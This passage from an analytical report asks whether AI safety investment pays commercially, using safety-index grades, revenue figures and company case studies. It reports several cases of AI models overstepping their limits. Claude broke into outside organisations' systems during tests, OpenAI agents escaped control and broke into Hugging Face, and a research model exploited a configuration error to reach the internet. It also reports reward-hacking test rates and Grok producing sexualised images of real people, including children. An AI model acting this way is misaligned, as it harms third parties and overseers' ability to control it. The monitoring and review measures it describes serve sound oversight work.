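Changes in score, by contrast, are if anything negatively correlated with revenue growth. Between the two summers, OpenAI's score rose by 0.18 and Anthropic's by 0.02, while xAI's fell by 0.58. Anthropic's revenue grew fastest, to at least 9.9 times its level in the third quarter of 2025, assuming it earned no more in that quarter than in the next. Revenue at SpaceX's AI segment grew to 9.3 times its earlier level, and OpenAI's to 2.6 times. The companies' ranks on the two measures differ by 2, 1 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 6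 and Spearman's *ρ* = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

This negative correlation is no better evidence than the positive ones. The segment's growth came mostly from renting out computers, which has little to do with whether customers care how xAI treats safety. The comparison also depends on the starting date. OpenAI's score was higher in July 2026 than a year before, but its letter grade had fallen from a C+ to a C since the December edition. The institute had also changed the test by adding two indicators and one reviewer.

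Since the speaker on *All-In* predicted in 2024 that careful companies would lose, the company with the best safety grade has grown faster than its largest rival and overtaken it. This counts against the strongest version of the prediction, because it shows that a careful company doesn't have to lose, but it doesn't show that being careful helped the company succeed.

### Other explanations for the pattern

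Rich companies can afford safety staff, so success might produce safety rather than the reverse. Money isn't sufficient, though, because Google and Meta score lower than Anthropic even though they could pay for larger safety teams. Anthropic also had the top score before it had the top revenue. But a young company can spend its investors' money long before it earns its own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, including the settlement over pirated books. Its investors were in effect paying for part of its safety work, presumably because they expected the company to succeed.

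The choice of companies may matter more. The institute mainly selects companies with the most capable models, based on a public leaderboard from April 2026, and adds some for regional balance. If caution had caused a company to fall behind or shut down, it would probably not be on the list. Comparing the survivors therefore can't show how many careful companies competition has driven out, which is the effect that worries people who study AI races.

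The scores also depend heavily on disclosure. The five companies that answered the survey all ranked above the four that didn't. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, and the answers give reviewers evidence they wouldn't otherwise have. xAI failed to answer for the first time in 2026 and fell from fourth place to seventh. Silence could lower a company's grade, but it could also result from poor practice, because a company with little to report may prefer not to answer. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety, and that it has to take official company reports as truthful.

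The current harms domain offers a partial check, since its benchmarks test the models directly. Anthropic still leads with a B−, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI gets an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each get a C−, which is much better than their grades in the other domains and above Meta's D−, although neither has published a safety framework. Their overall scores may reflect what they publish more than how their models behave. The three companies with revenue figures stay in the same order.

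Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, have a separate complaint. One indicator is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a company can hardly do once it has released the model itself. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is also a risk, and that open models are a check on it because outsiders can examine them. This defence of openness is reasonable, but it doesn't explain most of Mistral's grade. Mistral got an F in both safety frameworks and governance, and publishing a safety framework or setting up a channel for whistleblowers is no harder for an open-weight company.

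Axios noted that the reviewers include several prominent researchers who are very worried about catastrophic risk. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement the institute published with the grades. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Reviewers with these views may grade every company harshly, which would leave the ranking unchanged, but they could also grade more generously when a company's leaders share their fears. Anthropic's leaders often speak of catastrophic danger, while the index faults Mistral's leaders for playing it down.

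If one drops existential safety and averages the other five letter grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind remain the top three in the same order, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral remain the bottom three. The same is true if one drops information sharing instead. The reviewers' outlook could still have affected their grades in the other domains, but the ranking doesn't depend on the domain where one would expect it to matter most. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, the top-ranked company, for its military work, and four large companies, including Anthropic, for weakening their promises to pause.

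The law also affects the grades. Several companies published fuller safety frameworks when American and European disclosure rules were about to take effect, and the institute says that the ratings of the Chinese companies without frameworks largely reflect China's regulatory environment. What looks like a company's own choice may therefore sometimes be compliance with its country's rules. But the law doesn't fully explain the grades, since Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules.

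### A test of behaviour instead of policies

A second measure would be most useful if it came from different people and different evidence. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, is a poor candidate because the index takes its safety framework indicators and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that SaferAI judged the industry similarly harshly in July 2025, but given this overlap, agreement between the two wouldn't be surprising.

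Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* comes closer to an independent check because it measures how models behave. Gray Swan, a security company, writes its own tests, keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and publishes the results for each model. In its test of reward hacking, an AI agent gets an ordinary task it could complete by cheating. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

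OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November 2026, cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Attempts to extract help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9 percent of the time against Astra and 6.2 percent against Neon. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models had the worst results in the tracker's tests of models as autonomous agents.

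These results fit the index's ranking of OpenAI above Google DeepMind and its low marks for most open-weight developers. They also show a weakness in grading whole companies. Hydrogen and Neon both come from Google DeepMind, but Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often, so a customer who relied on the company's grade would miss this difference. But a model that rarely cheats in a test may still come from a company with poor governance, or one that would release its next model too soon.

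Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. When it announced its latest funding round, it said that developers use its tests in evaluating models before release, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had cited its work. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, according to a brief news summary, PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. None of this shows that the results are wrong, but OpenAI's lead would be more convincing if a tester without that connection had found it.

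### What the companies invest in safety

Grades and behaviour tests are only indirect evidence of alignment investment. Lennart Finke looked for more direct evidence in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which estimates safety's share of what three companies publish. He collected 59 OpenAI blog posts dating back to 2016, 86 Anthropic blog posts dating back to 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index dating back to 2023. He used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to see how the share changed over time.

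The share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal with OpenAI. The index, by contrast, put Anthropic well ahead in both summers.

The study's evidence is thin. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlap or nearly do, and a short blog post counts as much as a long research project. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate website that Finke had not searched, so he may have undercounted them. Another objected that companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so counting publications would overstate safety's share of their work. Google DeepMind, however, publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated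 to its language models, which lowers safety's share.

A falling share of safety posts also doesn't have to mean less safety work. If a company goes from 10 safety posts out of 20 to 20 out of 60, it has doubled the number of safety posts even though their share has dropped from a half to a third. Anthropic grew enormously over the years Finke studied, and he suggested that its product teams might simply have become more vocal.

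Audited safety budgets would be much better evidence, but none of the nine companies appears to publish one. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed to sell shares, gives many details of its costs. Financial Express lists $8.9 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, along with revenue, losses and cash, but no amount for safety. Safety spending would be hard to report separately anyway, because some safety work also improves the product, and an accountant would have to decide how much of that work to count.

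Anthropic's computing bill gives an idea of what a serious commitment to safety might cost. Gan's model of the AI race compared companies that devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety with companies that devote 25 percent. For Anthropic, 5 percent of the half-year's bill would be about $450 million, and 25 percent would be about $2.2 billion. The difference of nearly $1.8 billion is more than the $1.6 billion Anthropic reported as adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out certain costs. The comparison is crude, because much of the bill pays for answering customers' questions, and Anthropic could move computing power from other research instead of buying more. But if a company had to add that much safety work while its rivals added none, the cost could use up its operating profit.

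## Anthropic: what selling safety has earned and cost

Anthropic has the best safety grade of the nine companies and, since the spring of 2026, more revenue than OpenAI, so it is the strongest case for the view that safety pays. Its leaders have long argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top". If a company with some of the most capable models also makes them visibly safer, they argue, it will win customers, and rivals will have to become safer to win them back. If they are right, then in the two-firm game *d* is negative, where *d* is the market share a company gains by skipping safety while its rival does not.

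The argument works only if customers choose Anthropic at least partly for its safety and rivals copy the practices that cost money, not only the ones that look good.

### Growth and the stock market listing

Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. Revenue for the first half of the year was $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Mint, *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, 2026). Anthropic added the third quarter in an amended version on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the new quarterly figures, and subtracting them from the longer totals gives the figures for the quarters in between.

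| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | |
| October to December 2025 | $2.05 billion | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 131% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the amount it owed on paper. The operating result better reflects how the business is doing, and it went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and $2.0 billion in charges for matching its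 employees' donations. Safety spending wasn't among the main reasons it gave.

Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, began trading on 19 November. The offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most on record. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares fell as low as $73.85 within a week, then reached $122.18 on 3 December, which valued the company at roughly $1.63 trillion.

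Investors paid these prices after Anthropic had disclosed 93 pages of risks, including that AI could threaten humanity. Wharton School professor David Hsu said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. The share price therefore shows that investors expect large profits from Anthropic, but they could expect them whether or not they believe that safety sells.

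### Coding ability or safety

The main rival explanation is that customers bought Claude because it is good at writing software and doing other office work. Salesforce says that finance and health care customers preferred Anthropic for its security, which is evidence against this explanation, but it is only one partner's account. A bank may also consider only secure models and then choose the one that writes the best code.

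Anthropic's customer figures fit the rival explanation fairly well. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Over the same period, revenue for the preceding twelve months rose about thirteenfold. Anthropic put its net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent before, at about 900 percent. If that figure covers all customers and the same period, then for every dollar of earlier revenue, Anthropic later received nine dollars from existing customers and four from new ones. Existing customers would then account for 8 of the 12 dollars of growth, or about two thirds.

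A reputation for safety can help a company win a new customer. It is less likely to explain why an existing customer would use Claude nine times as much, because that customer presumably knew about the reputation from the start. The customer more likely found that Claude could do more of the work they needed done. Safety may still have mattered, since a business won't give sensitive tasks to a model it doesn't trust. Safety and capability also overlap, because a coding agent that ignores instructions is both less safe and less useful.

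Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the slower third quarter on Anthropic's models being weaker relative to the competition. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, he wrote, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Fable, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, had problems over the retention of customers' data. He also mentioned claims that customers use AI less at that time of year. If he is right about the models, Anthropic's reputation for safety did not prevent the slowdown when its products became less competitive.

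Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52 percent instead of 47 percent, still far below the second quarter's 144 percent.

But 47 percent was almost exactly the rate at the end of 2025, before the boom, and OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the same quarter. Mowshowitz's explanation would be more convincing if Anthropic had clearly fallen behind OpenAI. The figures fit equally well with an exceptional first half of 2026 that no company could have kept up.

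### The dispute with the Pentagon

Some businesses may have paid for Anthropic's safety rules, but one very large customer, the US Defense Department, objected to them. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government users. In September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

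In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). On 4 March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. As a result, Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer and could no longer sell to defence contractors for their Pentagon work.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. The first covers the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a national security system. In August a federal court in California struck down the designation under this law and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The second covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate what the government buys. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law,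 two to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety.

The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts, but the California court's injunction blocks the broader measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Contractors have to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

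In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

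The appeals court's reasoning could affect other companies' incentives more than the lost business does. The majority concluded that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company cannot access or change the model after delivering it. The training that makes Claude refuse certain tasks was therefore a defect for this buyer. The majority also held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Another AI company could reasonably conclude that setting the same two limits would lose it government work, however good its reasons.

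The dispute is a clear case of an externality, because limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons protect the people the government might watch or attack, not the buyer. The limits led the Pentagon to give up a product it was already using, which went further than refusing to pay for them.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Total revenue shows no sign of this. It grew by 144 percent in the first full quarter after the designation, and some people may even have become customers because they admired the refusal. But the total can't show how many consumers signed up in sympathy or how many contractors left. If the dispute had cost Anthropic $300 million in that quarter, for example, growth would have been 151 percent without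 it, a difference nobody would have noticed in the accounts.

Rapid growth also made the refusal easier to afford. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would have faced a much harder choice over the same two limits.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic has had accidents despite its good reputation for safety. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The company found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs and declined to name the organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic paused some of its training afterwards. Its top grade in the AI Safety Index is based on evidence from before the disclosure.

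The incident came early in the slow third quarter, and it may have put off some buyers. But customers who wanted to leave Anthropic over it would have struggled to find a large American developer without a similar incident. KTVU lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Google disclosed its cases in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

Anthropic's search of its own records shows a problem with relying on reputation to punish unsafe companies. Without reviewing its 141,000 runs, Anthropic would have had nothing to announce. If customers react to announcements, they may punish the company that looks hardest for its own failures and spare one that doesn't.

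Customers may also blame the whole industry for one company's failure. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation and hurt Anthropic's own business. Suppose an accident costs five equally large companies $100 million in lost sales, spread evenly. The company that caused it loses only $20 million, while its four rivals together lose $80 million, however careful they were. This gives Anthropic a business reason to want safety rules for its rivals, whatever its other motives.

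### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

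Anthropic made other sacrifices along with the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The second group is only about 2 percent of its 5,300 employees, but they could otherwise have made its models more capable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

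Part of this work protects Anthropic itself. It has set up restricted computing clusters to stop thieves from copying its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Those weights are among its most valuable property, so a company that cared only about profit would guard them too.

In the third quarter Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week. If its next model would raise sales by 10 percent, a six-week delay would cost it roughly $780 million in sales, plus the business of any customers who switch to a rival in the meantime and stay there. On Gan's illustrative figures for three racing companies, a company would accept that delay only if it reduced the accumulated danger by more than a tenth. So Anthropic either expects a large safety gain from the six weeks or is willing to give up some profit.

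Anthropic's money and ownership explain better than customer demand how it could do this. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale brought in about $79 billion more. The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders who dislike a delay can sell their shares but can't outvote the people who ordered it. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports.

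That promise has financial limits. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total $67.8 billion. A company with such bills can postpone a model by weeks but would struggle to stop growing for a year. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve its own AI. A six-week delay is longer than his reading would suggest, though probably too short for Anthropic to lose its place among the leaders.

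Now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, researchers could in principle use an event study to estimate what investors thought of the delay. The price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, from $91.88 to $106.45, according to an automated MarketBeat news item, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. But investors had other good news to react to, including an analyst's higher revenue estimate and the company's addition to a widely followed share index. The shares had also traded for less than two weeks, which is too short for a proper event study. The rise doesn't prove that investors like caution, but if they had considered the delay a disaster, the price would probably not have risen so much.

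### Rivals' behaviour and the question of cause

The AI Safety Index somewhat supports the claim that rivals follow Anthropic. Between summer 2025 and summer 2026, five of the six rivals with scores in both years narrowed the gap to Anthropic, and only xAI fell further behind. But disclosure laws may explain some of this, and publishing a policy is much easier than delaying a product.

The evidence would be stronger if a rival postponed a model to match Anthropic's delay, rather than because of a failure of its own. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but that was two months before Anthropic's delay, and OpenAI did it because it was worried about unauthorised behaviour by the model. In the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, Amodei called for regulators with the power to block the training and release of dangerous models, so he isn't relying on rivals to imitate Anthropic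 either.

It is hard to tell whether safety caused Anthropic's growth, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have grown had it done less safety work. Comparing it with OpenAI doesn't solve the problem, because the two companies differ in much more than safety. For instance, Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, while OpenAI has far more consumers, and demand from businesses may have grown faster. Even if safety work did raise Anthropic's sales, a second company might gain less from copying it, since only one company can be known as the safest.

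Buyers' decisions would be more informative than company totals. Suppose two models do equally well in a bank's trials and the bank pays 5 percent more for the one from the more careful company. That difference would measure what safety is worth to the bank, apart from coding ability. Comparisons across many buyers would show whether the bank was unusual. They would still measure only what buyers pay to protect themselves, and the Pentagon's response to Anthropic's two limits suggests that buyers can count protections for other people against the seller.

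## OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek: growth after safety failures

Sales or use went up at OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek after well-publicised safety failures. If buyers punish unsafe companies, such failures should lower a company's sales, user numbers or valuation. Governments did more than customers to penalise xAI and DeepSeek, while OpenAI paused training and held back a model on its own initiative.

Customers may have cared about the failures even though all three companies grew afterwards. The companies released better models around the same time, and these could have brought in more business than the failures drove away.

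### OpenAI's sales after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged within a week that its agents were responsible. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

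Customers could easily have heard about the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour, on an outside assessment. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026).

The first revenue figures after the break-in suggested that OpenAI had grown by about 75 percent in less than seven weeks. On 13 August, press reports based on unnamed sources put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, also from unnamed sources, that it was nearly $70 billion.

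Nine days later, Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the $70 billion figure came from an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic counts the full value of its sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI usually doesn't. By its usual method, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* relayed a Financial Times report that the August figure had the same problem.

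| Date of report | Annualised revenue | Treatment of partners' sales |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2026 | over $40 billion | adjusted to match Anthropic's method |
| 29 September 2026 | nearly $70 billion | adjusted to match Anthropic's method |
| 8 October 2026 | almost $50 billion | OpenAI's usual method |

OpenAI's revenue did grow. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that investors arrived at $70 billion by applying the 70 percent growth rate OpenAI had given them to the $40 billion from August. If that rate also holds under OpenAI's usual method, the August figure would have been about $29 billion.

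Quarterly revenue figures are mostly free of this confusion. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 18 percent in the second quarter and by nearly 50 percent in the third, to $10 billion. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in about two weeks into the third quarter, so OpenAI made most of that quarter's sales after the disclosure.

Businesses seem to have driven the increase. Mills reported in September that OpenAI's enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. The number of paying ChatGPT customers had grown only slightly since the second quarter, to about 100 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). This fits poorly with Amodei's argument that businesses reward trust and reliability, because the customers he expects to care most increased their spending soon after a serious failure.

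However, OpenAI gave customers other reasons to buy. On 3 September, between the two revenue reports, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, and sales then surged. The Straits Times also credits aggressive price cuts and AI agents that automate customers' work. OpenAI could afford the cuts because investors were covering its operating losses, which grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. A business might have worried about the break-in but still bought from OpenAI because the model was better and the price was lower.

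Switching to Anthropic wouldn't have been an obvious improvement, since Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. Customers who considered the whole industry unsafe could have stopped using AI, but few businesses seem to have done so.

### The slowdown in the autumn

OpenAI's growth then stopped. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's forecast for the quarter. People familiar with the matter mostly blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2.

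That explanation doesn't fit October very well, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.2 Astra until 17 November. Part of the answer may be that in late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due for release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. Customers therefore had no new version of OpenAI's best model for nearly two months.

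If the missing model slowed sales, OpenAI lost revenue because of its caution, not because of the break-in. The forecast must have been about $62 billion, so the shortfall was roughly $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. If the missing model accounted for a quarter of this, it cost OpenAI about $250 million a month in sales. Customers might also have reacted late to the break-in, but the people who explained the slowdown to reporters didn't mention this.

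Delaying the model's release may also have protected OpenAI's business. An agent that exceeds its instructions can damage customers' own files or accounts as well as other people's, so a company that expected customers to notice would have had a commercial reason to wait.

Investors also kept funding OpenAI. Its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, up 47 percent from $852 billion. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI reduced both its target valuation and the size of the funding round. Investors said they had become more worried about its finances. They had good reason to worry even without a safety failure, because OpenAI was losing far more money than Anthropic and had about $750 billion in computing commitments.

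OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that chief executive Sam Altman told Fortune in September that the company would not list in 2026 and mentioned the work still to do on safety and alignment. But safety may not have been the reason for the timing. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) notes that the company's finance chief had already told employees in August that it would be public in 2027. She pointed out that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility.

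### The costs OpenAI accepted

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the changes to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework.

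OpenAI's new security rules caused "significant costs and delays" to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI expanded a system that checks what models do while they use tools. Staff must pause suspicious activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI estimates that running a model with this monitoring takes 20 percent more computing power.

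Companies rarely publish such a specific figure for alignment investment. In the two-firm game, the cost of monitoring would be part of *c*, the cost of safety. If running a group of agents costs $1 million, monitoring them adds $200,000, which a rival that doesn't monitor its agents can spend on research or lower prices. The percentage doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing, and the cost varies between workloads.

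Despite these measures, a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, OpenAI cut off the models' internet access and used teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its defences. The agents found some that it had not known about.

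Outsiders still depend partly on OpenAI's word that its defences now work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Since OpenAI began reviewing its agents' behaviour after the July break-in, it has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by the agents.

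OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, while Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI stopped work after things had gone wrong. Each company decided for itself how long to wait. Customers don't seem to have forced OpenAI's decision, since their spending was rising when it announced the August pause. OpenAI may have feared liability, new laws or another accident.

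### Grok's offensive posts and sexualised images

Outsiders could see xAI's failures because its chatbot, Grok, posts answers on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologised, blaming a faulty update.

A second scandal began at the end of December 2025. Users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results. Some of the images showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

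The July posts did not noticeably hurt sales. According to press reports, xAI's own revenue nearly doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2025, to $107 million. But xAI released a more capable model, Grok 4, the day after the posts, so the scandal's effect on revenue cannot be separated from the new model's.

Use of Grok also grew during the image scandal. Apptopia, a company that tracks apps, estimated that Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14 percent in December 2025 to 17.8 percent in January 2026. X promotes Grok to its own users, which probably helped. Some people may also have come because Grok had no safeguard against making the images. The harm fell on the people in the photographs. Better information wouldn't correct this externality, because these users knew what Grok was doing.

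Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general and the European Commission began their own that month. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers and then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Malaysia lifted its block later in January. Bad publicity may also have influenced X, but a company that is gaining users has little commercial reason to remove a popular feature unless it risks a penalty.

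The US government was also becoming a bigger customer. On 14 July 2025, less than a week after the antisemitic posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling. Officials had presumably chosen the companies before the scandal. In September 2025, xAI agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency.

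The Pentagon continued to work with xAI after the image scandal. On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon would bring Grok into its networks. In February 2026, xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems for all lawful purposes, the condition that Anthropic had refused. In choosing a supplier, the Pentagon gave more weight to whether a company would accept its terms than to its chatbot's safety record with the public.

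### Why SpaceX's value says little about Grok

Investors kept financing xAI too. It announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January 2026, during the image scandal, although investors had probably agreed to most of it earlier. In February, Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so this price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

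SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026, and its shares fell sharply after a strong debut, as CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports. Its share price can't show what investors thought of its chatbot Grok either, because the company also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access.

SpaceX also profits from the success of a rival, Anthropic, which has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing power. The payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). At that rate, SpaceX would receive $9.3 billion a quarter, more than its entire AI segment earned in the third quarter. The segment could therefore keep growing even if every Grok customer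 left.

### DeepSeek's popularity and its security tests

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. R1 could solve difficult problems about as well as OpenAI's best public model at the time. A week after the release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

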